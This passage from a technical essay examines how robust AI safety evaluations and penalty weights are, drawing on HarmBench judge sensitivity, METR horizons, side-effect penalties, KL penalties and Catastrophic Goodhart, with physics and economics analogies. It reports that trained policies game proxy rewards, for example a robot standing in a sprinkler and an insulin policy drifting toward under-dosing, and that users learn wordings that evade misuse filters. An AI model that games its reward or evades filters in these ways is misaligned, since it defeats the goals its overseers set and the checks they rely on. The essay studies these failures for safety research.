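Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much HarmBench results depend on the judge's instructions. HarmBench gives AI models 400 harmful requests, and another AI model judges their answers. Zhang wrote 12 versions of the judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and applied them to the same answers from six models. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording alone, with the same structure and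 style, could move it by 20 percentage points. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 versions, so that conclusion is robust, but the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed with the wording. The study doesn't establish which wording is most accurate, because nobody checked the verdicts against human judgements.

Some of the variation in a multiverse analysis may be noise. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured that noise by running every version at least twice. A GPT-4.1 judge compared two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions. Repeating the default instructions moved the overall score by only about one point, but changed the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts. These changes mostly cancelled out. Instructions that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes. Without the reruns, a reader might have attributed all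 of those changes to the instructions, which account for about 7 points.

The robustness needed depends on the use. Yorke's judge is consistent enough to compare the two models overall, but not to label individual answers for training or safety review. Even its overall ranking varied when it ranked more models. Three identical runs placed the same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

Scaling laws do badly on this test. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers and found that most didn't meaningfully validate their law and only 19 provided analysis code. They also refitted laws to three sets of data under many reasonable choices, and every kind of choice they tried affected the result. In one check, the choice of experiments largely determined their estimate of the best ratio of training data to model size, for which a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens (word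 fragments) per parameter. When they used only models with ratios of 18 or less, the estimated optimum for large models was below 18, and when they used only ratios of 22 or more, it was above 22.

METR's results look more robust by comparison. Fitting other reasonable curves changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7. METR (2026) also estimates that different conventions for timing the human workers could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. Most of these changes stay within the published confidence intervals, and METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the analysis.

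A multiverse can also reveal failures. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reran a study that used software to classify texts. One language model failed completely in 36 cases because of poor hyperparameter settings. Published studies rarely mention such failures because researchers usually tune the settings and report the best configuration. An older, simpler method was comparatively robust and would probably have led to the same conclusions.

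The share of analyses that agree is not the probability that the conclusion is right. The share depends on which options someone judged defensible, and adding ten similar variants of one option changes it without adding information. The analyses may also all have the same flaw. If every version of a side-effect penalty ignores harm to people outside the test room, their agreement doesn't make the omission safe.

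### Few independent cases and rare harms

All these tests are weaker when there are few independent cases. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for judging leading models in 2025. An AI usually attempts each task eight times, which gives 112 results. If all 112 were independent, a success rate of 50% would have a standard error of 5 percentage points. But if an AI nearly always gets the same result each time it attempts a task, there are effectively only 14 independent results and the standard error is 13 points. More attempts at the same tasks would reduce the 5-point figure but not the 13-point one.

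The task times are uncertain too. In the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who works with METR says that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks have times from people who completed them. The other times are estimates, and METR found that one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that even its updated suite has relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do.

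With few cases, a fair test often has to end without a verdict. Under a small-sample version of AIC, a second parameter must cut squared error by 13% to be justified when there are 20 observations, and by 81% when there are six. Canale notes that most studies of how safety problems change with scale compare only two to five model sizes. In a pilot with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Canale set the decision rules in advance and allowed "undetermined" as a result. The effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the estimated exponent relating effort to model size was 0.89. An exponent above 1 would mean that effort grows faster than model size, but there wasn't enough evidence to tell whether the true value was above or below 1.

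Rare harms cause the same difficulty even in large datasets, because these tests depend on the number of harmful cases. Suppose a team has 200 test runs and one of them ends in serious harm. In five-part cross-validation, when the team holds out the part containing that run, it chooses the penalty weight λ from 160 harmless runs and will probably set it too low. When it holds out any other part, the held-out runs are all harmless, so they can't reveal that λ is too low. Shuffling doesn't help much either. A heuristic that flags 10 of the 200 runs as dangerous, including the harmful one, catches all the harm in the data, but it would also do so in 5% of shuffled datasets.

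If no run is harmful, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the harm rate is zero, and the data give only an upper limit on the true rate. HarmBench has 25 harassment requests, and in Zhang's study the judge rated no answer to them as harmful under any version of its instructions. The measured sensitivity to wording was therefore exactly zero, but this does not establish perfect robustness, because for any one model, no harmful answers in 25 is compatible with a true harm rate as high as 11%.

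Comparing settings takes even more data. If one value of λ leads to harm in 1 run in 1,000 and another in 2 in 1,000, a team needs about 23,500 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few teams can do that many runs, so they may also count near misses, such as forbidden actions that a safeguard blocked. Near misses are more common than harms, but they are a good substitute only if changing λ affects both in the same way.

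## What does it mean when no value of the weight works?

Sometimes a team tries many values of a penalty weight, λ, and none gives acceptable behaviour. Low values let the system do harm, high values make it useless, and values in between are no better. Probably either the penalty measures the wrong thing or subtracting a weighted penalty is the wrong kind of rule, and more tuning won't fix either problem. But the team may instead have tried too few values, or training may have gone wrong for an unrelated reason.

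### How side-effect penalties measure disturbance

A side-effect penalty depends on a measure of how much a system has disturbed its surroundings. Lindner and colleagues describe two well-known ways to calculate it. One, relative reachability, compares the situations a system can still bring about with those it could have brought about from the baseline. Suppose a household robot could put a room into 100 different arrangements, 60 of which include an intact vase. If it breaks the vase, it loses those 60, but if it moves a chair, it loses none, because it can move the chair back.

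Attainable utility preservation, which Overman and Bayati's controller builds on, penalizes the robot for changing how well it could achieve a list of other goals it might have had. The penalty is the average size of these changes, counting gains as well as losses. Suppose the list has two goals, displaying the vase and reaching the door. If breaking the vase lowers the robot's best possible score on the first goal from 1 to 0 and raises it on the second from 0.8 to 0.9, the penalty is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55.

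Both measures need a baseline, and with a bad baseline, every λ can fail. In one example, a robot earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. For any λ above zero, the robot does best to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. At λ = 0 it has no reason to put the vase back, but it is also not penalized for any other damage.

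A later baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This removes the incentive to put the vase back. But suppose the robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The robot incurs the penalty when it opens the door, and closing the door afterward doesn't reduce that penalty, so no λ gives the robot a reason to close it. Lindner and colleagues conclude that neither baseline is satisfactory.

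### The chemical plant

In another of their examples, an AI system runs a chemical plant. Its reward is proportional to production, and its penalty is λ times the mass of waste the plant releases, compared with an idle plant. Some of the possible reactions release harmless gases such as oxygen and others release poison, but the penalty counts a tonne of oxygen the same as a tonne of poison. Suppose the options are these:

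| Option | Production | Waste (tonnes) | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle plant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| reaction that releases poison | 10 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| reaction that releases oxygen | 9 | 8 | 1 | −15 |

The poisonous reaction makes more product and less waste than the harmless one, so it scores higher at every λ. The system runs the poisonous reaction when λ is below 2.5 and shuts the plant down when λ is above 2.5, so no value of λ makes it choose the harmless reaction. If the penalty counted only poison, the harmless reaction would score 9 at every λ, and the system would choose it whenever λ was above 0.25.

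It is hard to decide which changes the penalty should count. Designers use a general penalty on change so that they don't have to list every kind of harm, but separating poison from oxygen requires part of that list. Lindner and colleagues call this an open problem. A penalty on all change also discourages good side effects, such as finding a free way to capture carbon dioxide.

Chaotic surroundings cause a similar failure. If small actions eventually change the weather, every action leads to a world very different from the baseline. A high λ makes the system do nothing, and with a low λ the penalty for causing a hurricane is hardly larger than the penalty for changing tomorrow's clouds. The problem is worse for more capable systems because they can predict more of the consequences of their actions. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the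 action, instead of comparing two specific futures. An action that rearranges the clouds but leaves the chance of a hurricane unchanged would then receive only a small penalty.

### Lowering the weight in steps

Even when some λ works, a team may not find it. The obvious procedure is to start with a λ so large that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the range of λ that is both useful and safe can be very small. A team might lower λ a million times while the system does nothing, then skip that range on the next step and land in the dangerous one.

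Suppose a system can do nothing, take a modest action with a benefit of 6 and an impact of 4, or take a dangerous action with a benefit of 10 and an impact of 7. The modest action scores highest only when λ is between 1⅓ and 1½. If a team starts at λ = 10 and lowers it by 1 each time, the system will still do nothing at λ = 2. At λ = 1, it will take the dangerous action, which scores 3 while the modest one scores 2.

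Smaller steps would solve this, but not if the dangerous action had an impact of 6. As λ decreased, the system would then switch from doing nothing to taking the dangerous action at λ = 1⅔, and it would never choose the modest one. The modest action gives 1.5 points of benefit per unit of impact and the dangerous one gives 1.67, so any λ low enough to make the modest action worthwhile makes the dangerous one even more worthwhile. A rule that forbade any impact above 5 would lead to the modest action in both cases. The penalty here measures impact correctly, but it fails because it gives every unit of impact the same weight.

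Armstrong and Levinstein also think there may be no safe range for a very powerful AI, because people would report and discuss anything it visibly did, which could affect economic policy or the future of AI research. They therefore propose changing what the penalty covers. In one scheme, two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each AI's penalty is calculated as if the other AI were switched off, in which case the laser would miss and little would change. Both AIs can therefore give the right coordinate and receive only a small penalty, although together they have an enormous effect.

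### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A KL penalty can fail at every weight too. In the earlier three-answer example, the reward model scored the good answer correctly at 1 but scored a rare falsehood at 5, when its true reward was −5. The best KL coefficient, β ≈ 2, still raised the expected true reward to 0.36. Suppose the reward model scores the falsehood at 20 instead:

| β | False answers | Expected true reward |
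|---|---|---|
| untrained | 0.1% | 0.294 |
| 28 | 0.2% | 0.296 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.283 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.082 |
| 2 | 94.9% | −4.72 |

The old setting, β = 2, is now disastrous. The best setting is about 28, but it improves the true reward by only 0.002. A β high enough to keep the falsehood rare also prevents the model from learning to give the good answer more often.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. It treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and the result depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function, and light-tailed otherwise. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, then for any average proxy reward you choose, some policy achieves it with a KL divergence from that model as close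 to zero as you like.

To see how, suppose the chance that an answer scores above x is 1/x³. A new policy gives such answers with probability 10/x and otherwise behaves as before. They contribute at least 10 points to its average proxy reward. The table shows the resulting KL divergence, and what it would be if the chance of scoring above x were e^−x, which is a light tail:

| x | Answers scoring above x | KL with a heavy tail | KL with a light tail |
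|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 |

With the light tail, gaining the 10 points always requires a KL of nearly 10, so a large enough β makes the penalty exceed the gain. With the heavy tail, the required KL shrinks towards zero, so even at a higher β the gain still exceeds the penalty for answers that are rarer and score even higher. A controller that holds the KL at a target doesn't help either, because any KL above zero allows unlimited proxy reward. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average ends up no higher than the starting model's as the KL approaches zero. The paper's title refers to this outcome and to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

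The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. It doesn't strictly apply to the three-answer example, since the rewards for a finite list of answers can't be heavy-tailed and a large enough β will always bring back the untrained model. Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve describes it well.

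Lowering β raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit. Independence is a strong condition, though. Suppose the quality of answers follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for answers below −1 or above 1, but adds an error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 to those in between. The proxy is then right on average at every level of quality, but a score above 6 is about a million times as likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large error as from an excellent answer.

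Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models by scoring 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result for the larger model on random strings. They also searched for texts that the larger model would overrate, though they covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 points, so the KL penalty would easily outweigh the gain. Since Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall under heavy optimisation anyway, Kwa and colleagues suspect that real errors are light-tailed but not independent of quality.

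One remedy for heavy-tailed errors is to cap the reward. If the team in the three-answer example capped the proxy at 1, the falsehood would score the same as the good answer, and the true reward would approach 0.98 as β fell towards zero. But someone has to know that 1 is the right cap. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. With a capped reward, it would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses. Another remedy is to use a different penalty, such as chi-squared. With the weight from the formula in the section on deriving λ, the model gives the good answer 93% of the time and the true reward is 0.58.

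### Five simulations and two kinds of penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tested that formula's main idea, which is to penalise changes in the situations a policy gets into as well as changes in its choices. They used five environments:

- In the traffic simulation from the first section, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is a short commute.
- In a pandemic simulation, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
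- In a simulation of diabetes patients, the policy gives insulin, and the proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- A chatbot trains on a small reward model, with a larger one as the true reward.
- A robot waters tomatoes in a small grid, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better. "Visits" means how often the policy reaches each situation or, in some versions, how often it reaches each situation and takes a given action there. Each penalty column shows the best result with either KL or chi-squared.

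| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as actions | – |
| tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

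In the insulin simulation, no weight on the action penalty did better than the base policy. The base policy scored −72.6, while the best KL penalty on actions scored −73.4 and the best chi-squared penalty on actions scored −74.8. Penalising both visited states and actions raised the score to −47.6 with chi-squared and −48.9 with KL. Changing what the penalty measured recovered most of the possible improvement, while switching between KL and chi-squared made little difference.

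In this case, the policy learns to save money by giving slightly less insulin each time. Each dose is close to what the base policy would give, but the shortfalls add up until the patient's blood glucose is far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions has no term for blood glucose, so its weight is either too low to prevent the drift or so high that the policy can't improve.

Penalties on actions worked in the traffic simulation and, to a lesser extent, in the tomato simulation. In the pandemic simulation, neither kind of penalty came close to matching the results of training on the true reward, probably because staying near the base policy is a poor substitute for the missing political cost.

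The scores are optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues picked each weight by its true reward. Even with that advantage, they found no weight on actions that beat the base policy in the insulin simulation, which makes the failure more telling. Penalising visited states and actions still takes some tuning, since only three of the seven chi-squared weights they tried in that simulation beat the base policy and the other four did worse.

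### Changing the method instead of β

Work on language models from 2026 also found that changing the method helped more than tuning β. Ackermann and colleagues periodically reset the reference model in the KL penalty to the current model. For a small summarisation model, these resets beat every fixed β they tried. The resets also beat lowering β after the reward had stopped rising. With resets, a model with 2.8 billion parameters won 76.4% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 68.5% with a fixed β. A smaller model from another family won 70.2% with resets and 54.1% with a fixed β.

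The measurements support the proposed explanation. After each reset, the gradient became steep and then flattened, and the reward model became more accurate as the gradient flattened. If that explains the improvement, β was a poor substitute for directly controlling how sharply the reward changes around the policy that training settles on.

Resets weren't always better. They made no difference for a fourth summarisation model (82.0% against 82.5%). On following instructions, they beat a tuned KL penalty by half a percentage point for the smallest model, but lost to it by half a point for the middle one and by 3.6 points for the largest. The penalty on steep gradients, which did best there, also has a weight that Ackermann and colleagues had to tune.

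A second approach changes the reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the reward model's scores for a prompt could be wrong by up to a fixed total amount. They look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the best policy's reward under the corrected scores. Suppose two answers score 3 and 2, and the scores could be wrong by up to 4 points in total. The method gives the first answer 62.5% of the time and the second 37.5%. A more traditional method, which maximises the worst-case reward, would give each answer half the time and so ignore the ranking.

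A small chatbot was trained on one reward model and evaluated with another. At its best point in training, the regret method raised the chatbot's score on the second model by 1.43. Two standard algorithms without a KL penalty raised it by 1.27 and 1.20, and the traditional worst-case method by only 0.79. This supports changing the reward, but it doesn't show that the new method beats a well-chosen β, because the main comparison didn't include a tuned KL penalty. The new method also has free parameters, including the total error it allows for and how fast that allowance grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

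### When the search or the training is at fault

In the chemical plant, arithmetic rules out every λ, but an experiment rules out only the values that someone tried, and only if the training worked. In the insulin experiments, the best chi-squared weight on actions was the largest of the seven that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, so a larger one might have done better. Their search with KL is stronger evidence, because it covered 14 weights over a 20,000-fold range and the best was not at either end. But a strong enough penalty should keep the policy at the base policy's −72.6, and the policy trained with the largest KL weight scored −88.6, so either that weight was still too small or the training itself did damage.

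A search can also be too coarse to find a weight that works. The chatbot experiment used nine weights, each roughly three times the one before. Five of the chi-squared weights beat the base policy, but only two of the KL weights did. A team that tested only 0.00025, 0.008 and 0.25 would have concluded that no KL penalty works, although 0.025 and 0.08 both do.

Results also vary by chance between runs with the same weight. In five runs at the best KL weight, a judge preferred the trained chatbot's answers to the base policy's 51.5% of the time in the median run but only 12% in the worst. A team that did only one run per weight might have rejected the best weight.

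Poor optimisation is harder to spot. In the tomato example, training directly on the true reward scored 8.54, less than the 9.17 from the proxy with a penalty, so training there doesn't reliably find the best policy even when the reward is right. For penalties that keep a system near its base policy, a simple check is to compare the total score after training with the base policy's. The base policy has no penalty, so its total is just its proxy reward. Suppose that is 10, and a training run ends with a proxy reward of 14 and a weighted penalty of 6. The total of 8 is lower than the base policy's, so training failed to maximise the score it was given, and the run is no evidence against the weight. If the total were 12 and the true reward had still fallen, the problem would be the weight, because a worse policy would be scoring higher than a better one.

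## What does it mean when the best value changes from one setting to another?

Suppose a company predicts the harm its AI agents will cause with the heuristic harm = λ × autonomy, where autonomy is the number of hours an agent works unsupervised. In fact, harm = 2 × autonomy × access, where access measures how much of the computer network the agent can change. Two offices give their agents different access:

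| Office | Access | Harm after 1, 2 and 3 hours | Fitted λ | Harm ÷ (autonomy × access) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4, 8, 12 | 4 | 2 |

The heuristic fits perfectly in each office and would pass any held-out test there. But if office B uses office A's λ = 1, it will underestimate harm by a factor of four. Fitting both offices together gives λ = 2.5, which is wrong for both. If the formula includes access, the coefficient is 2 everywhere.

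Two offices aren't enough to show that access is the missing variable. If office B also has four times as many staff, a formula with staff in place of access would give an equally steady coefficient. A third office with access of 1 and an unusual number of staff could distinguish the two explanations, since λ should be 2 there if access is the cause.

Statisticians call a related problem omitted-variable bias. Suppose the true relationship is a sum, harm = 2 × autonomy + 3 × access, and an analyst fits a straight line to autonomy alone. The fitted slope is then

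2 + 3 × (the change in access that goes with one more unit of autonomy)

At a firm where access is unrelated to autonomy, the fitted slope of harm on autonomy is 2, the correct value. If a firm gives agents 0.5 more units of access for each extra unit of autonomy, the slope is 3.5. If a cautious firm removes one unit of access for each extra unit of autonomy, the slope is −1, and autonomy appears to prevent harm. The agents are equally dangerous at all three firms, but the slope also depends on each firm's access policy.

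### Fermi's constant and the W boson

Physics has a case of a fitted constant that stood in for a missing mechanism. In 1933, Enrico Fermi proposed a theory of beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. He assumed that the four particles interact at a single point, with a strength set by a constant, G, that physicists had to measure. The Particle Data Group's *Electroweak Model and Constraints on New Physics* (2019) gives its value as 1.1663787 × 10⁻⁵ GeV⁻². A GeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass, and a proton's mass is about 0.94 GeV.

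The theory also predicted data that were not used to set G. Pich (1998), in *Effective Field Theory*, shows how to measure G from the decay of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, and then use that value to predict how often the tau, which is heavier still, decays into an electron and two neutrinos. Given the two particles' masses and lifetimes, the prediction is 17.77% of tau decays. Experiments found 17.786%, with an uncertainty of 0.072 percentage points.

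Yet the units of G, one over energy squared, implied that the theory would fail at high energies. Willenbrock, in *Higgs Physics*, a talk from 1996, explains why. The size of an effect at energy E depends on G × E², which is a pure number, and each further correction brings in another factor of G × E²:

| Energy (GeV) | G × E² |
|---|---|
| 0.106 (a muon's mass) | 0.00000013 |
| 10 | 0.0012 |
| 100 | 0.12 |
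| 300 | 1.05 |

At low energies, the corrections are negligible. Near 300 GeV, they are all about equally large, and each has its own unknown coefficient, so the theory can't predict anything. Willenbrock gets a more careful estimate of 600 GeV from the rule that probabilities can't exceed 1. *Resurrecting the Standard Model Effective Field Theory interferences at colliders* (2025) uses a slightly different version of that rule and puts the upper limit at about 875 GeV. The electromagnetic coupling, 1/137, has no units, so it implies no such limit.

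In the later theory, the particles don't meet at a point. They exchange another particle, the W boson, which has mass M and interacts with strength g. At energies far below M, the exchange looks like Fermi's point interaction, with

G/√2 = g² / (8M²)

Physicists can check this with numbers from other experiments. The theory gives g² as 4π times the electromagnetic coupling, divided by a quantity of about 0.231 that experiments on the related Z boson measure. Using the high-energy coupling of 1/127, g² is 0.428. The W's mass is 80.4 GeV, so

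G = √2 × 0.428 / (8 × 80.4²) ≈ 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ GeV⁻²

which is within half a percent of the measured value. Two experiments at CERN discovered the W in 1983. According to the Particle Data Group (2026), a fit that leaves out all direct measurements of the W predicts a mass of 80.357 GeV, with an uncertainty of 0.006. The measured mass is 80.369, with an uncertainty of 0.013.

The W also explains how the best value of G would change with energy. If energy E passes through the W, the interaction is stronger than Fermi's formula predicts by a factor of M²/(M² − E²), where M is the W's mass. Keeping Fermi's formula would mean raising G by 1% at 8 GeV, by 33% at 40 GeV and fourfold at 70 GeV. In muon decay, the change is only about two parts in a million, so physicists could measure a steady G through decades of low-energy experiments. Fermi's theory stops being useful near the W's mass, well below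 the energy at which it becomes inconsistent.

*Warped Extra Dimensions* (2011) explains that the weak force seems weak at low energies because the W is heavy. The force's coupling, g²/4π, is about 1/29, more than four times the electromagnetic one. The small value of G could also easily have been misread as a sign of a small coupling. Low-energy experiments couldn't have corrected this mistake, because G depends only on the ratio of M to g. A W of 12.3 GeV with g = 0.1 would have given the same G.

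A similar check on units can help with a safety heuristic. Suppose λ is €4,000 of harm per unsupervised hour, and the most an agent could destroy is worth €400,000. The heuristic must fail by 100 hours, because beyond that it predicts more harm than is possible. It will probably fail sooner, as Fermi's theory did. The check gives an upper limit on the hours the heuristic can cover but doesn't identify the missing mechanism. Willenbrock describes a theory of pions, another kind of particle, whose constant has the same units as G and implies failure at about 0.45 GeV. Many new particles appear in that case, rather than a single one that fixes the theory. The missing mechanism was quarks, as it was in Dyson's calculations.

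### The Lucas critique

People react to rules, unlike the missing variables in the cases so far, so a fitted coefficient can change because someone acts on it. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 about the models that governments used to choose policies.

The link between inflation and unemployment shows how it works. Suppose employers hire more people when prices rise faster than everyone expected, because they agreed wages earlier. In a simple version,

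unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in percent. For years, the central bank aims for 2% inflation and misses slightly in both directions, so people expect 2%. An economist who plots unemployment against inflation finds that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. The government wants 3% unemployment, so it raises inflation to 8%. This works until people expect 8% and negotiate wages accordingly. Unemployment then returns to 6%, while inflation stays at 8%.

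The original coefficient described how people behaved under one policy. It wasn't due to noise, and more data from the years of 2% inflation would only have made it look more certain. Including expected inflation in the formula gives a steady 0.5 under both policies, just as including access gave a steady 2 in both offices. Lucas therefore wanted models built from things that don't change with policy, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Deciding which things those are requires another assumption, which may be wrong.

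The same thing can happen with a misuse filter. Suppose a company's filter catches 80% of harmful requests, so the company estimates the total by multiplying the number of blocked requests by 1.25. Forty blocked requests mean about 50 attempts. If the company starts suspending accounts with blocked requests, users have a reason to learn wordings that get through. If the filter then catches only 20% of harmful requests, the right multiplier is 5, and forty blocked requests mean about 200 attempts. A company still using 1.25 would estimate 50 and might conclude that misuse hadn't changed.

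### Learning rates and the width of a network

Machine learning researchers removed most of the drift in one parameter's best value by rewriting the parameter. That parameter, the learning rate, sets how far each training step changes a neural network's weights, the numbers it learns. The best rate usually depends on the network's width, the number of units in each layer. In one test in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), widening an image classifier from 256 to 8,192 units changed the best rate by roughly a factor of ten. At the narrowest network's best rate, the widest network performed very badly or its training diverged.

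*Tensor Programs V* uses an analogy to explain why the best value changes. If we add n random numbers, each +1 or −1, the total is typically about √n in size. Suppose we want to multiply the total by a constant c to get a result of about 1. The best c is 0.1 for 100 numbers and 0.01 for 10,000, so copying 0.1 to the larger case gives a result ten times too big. But if we write c as α/√n, the best α is 1 in both cases. Someone who tunes α on a small problem can copy it to a large one, because the formula now includes n, which caused the best c to change.

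The corresponding method for networks, maximal update parametrisation (μP), rescales the initial weights and learning rates of different layers according to their width. With Adam, a common training algorithm, it divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by their width. Researchers tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and copied the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as one full training run.

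μP came with an explanation, which later tests have undermined. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured what happens inside language models during training. μP assumes that in a wider network, a weight change of a given relative size has a larger effect on a layer's output, so the relative changes should be smaller. Kosson and colleagues found that this holds only briefly at the start. For most of training, a given relative change has about the same effect at any width.

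The learning rate still transfers because of weight decay, a separate setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. After a while, the relative size of each change depends on the square root of learning rate × weight decay. Suppose a team makes a network 16 times as wide, so μP divides the learning rate by 16. There are two common ways to treat weight decay:

| Weight decay | Learning rate × weight decay | Relative change per step, later in training |
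|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 1/16 as large | 1/4 as large |
| multiplied by 16 | unchanged | unchanged |

In the top row, training follows μP's theory throughout, but the best learning rate transferred poorly. In the bottom row, weight decay eventually cancels μP's adjustment, and the best learning rate transferred well. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly makes the start of training gentler. They could largely reproduce its benefit without μP by raising the learning rate more gradually at the beginning. The theory correctly predicted that the best value would be stable, but it was mostly wrong about why.

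*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) doesn't contradict this. It defines transfer as the best learning rate settling at a constant above zero as the width grows, and proves it for a simplified, linear network. Kosson and colleagues trace much of the failure in real training to batches of data that are large compared with the width, which a proof about ever wider networks doesn't cover.

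The right way to rewrite the parameter also depends on the design of the network. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) found no learning rate transfer in a design called nGPT, but nearly perfect transfer after a change to its parametrisation. It also notes that researchers disagree about whether settings transfer to networks with more layers.

An alternative is to leave the parameter as it is and fit a formula to the drift. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, and found that the best learning rate was proportional to

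(model size)^−0.22 × (amount of data)^−0.35

Under the fitted formula, a model ten times as large needs a learning rate about 40% lower, and ten times as much data lowers the rate by about 55%. When models with 4 and 12 billion parameters were trained on 500 billion tokens, the fitted formula led to better results on tests of knowledge at both sizes than an extended version of μP. The larger model was four times the size of any used for the fit, so this tested whether the formula holds beyond the range it was fitted on. But it doesn't show why μP did worse. The extension had to cover depth, amount of data and a design that uses only part of the network for each token, and any of those adjustments could have been at fault.

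Fitting a formula to the changing value can be good engineering without explaining why the value changes. Van der Waals's equation for fluids has a parameter, *a*, that lumps together several kinds of attraction between molecules. Hasse and Lenhard describe how engineers predicted boiling much better by letting *a* vary with temperature. The engineers chose the formula for *a*(*T*) because it fitted, and it contains more adjustable parameters.

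### A separate term for the model's error

An analyst who knows that a model is incomplete, but not what is missing, can add a correction term like those in the first section. The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed one in 2001. In a simple form,

observation = model's prediction at setting θ + δ(x) + noise

Here θ is the parameter, x describes the conditions, and the discrepancy δ(x) is how far off even the best version of the model is under those conditions. The analyst usually assumes that δ is a smooth curve of moderate size and estimates it together with θ.

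In 2014, Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan tested the idea on an imaginary machine. The model is work = θ × effort, where θ is the machine's efficiency without friction. The true efficiency is 0.65, but friction reduces the work to 0.65 × effort / (1 + effort/20). These are the exact values for four levels of effort, with the discrepancy that each of two values of θ would require:

| Effort | Work | Work ÷ effort | δ if θ = 0.65 | δ if θ = 0.56 |
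|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | 0.619 | −0.031 | +0.059 |
| 2 | 1.182 | 0.591 | −0.118 | +0.062 |
| 3 | 1.696 | 0.565 | −0.254 | +0.016 |
| 4 | 2.167 | 0.542 | −0.433 | −0.073 |

The best θ at each level is work divided by effort, and it falls steadily. The best single value is about 0.56 if the model has no discrepancy term. Adding one allows both 0.56 and 0.65 to reproduce the data exactly, but a method that favours small corrections will tend towards 0.56.

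The data alone therefore can't separate θ from δ, as Wilkinson and Lanyon warned. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan found that recovering the true efficiency required both adding δ and having realistic prior knowledge about it. An engineer might know that friction can only reduce the work, which rules out any θ below 0.619. If the engineer also knows that the share lost to friction approaches zero as effort does, extending the third column back to zero effort gives a θ of about 0.65.

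Even the true value of θ doesn't help much with prediction if the model still lacks the mechanism. At an effort of 20, the machine does 6.5 units of work. The model predicts 11.2 with θ = 0.56 and 13 with the correct θ = 0.65. Both predictions are much too high, but the wrong value gets closer because it includes some of the friction. A smooth δ estimated from efforts of 1 to 4 is also unreliable at 20.

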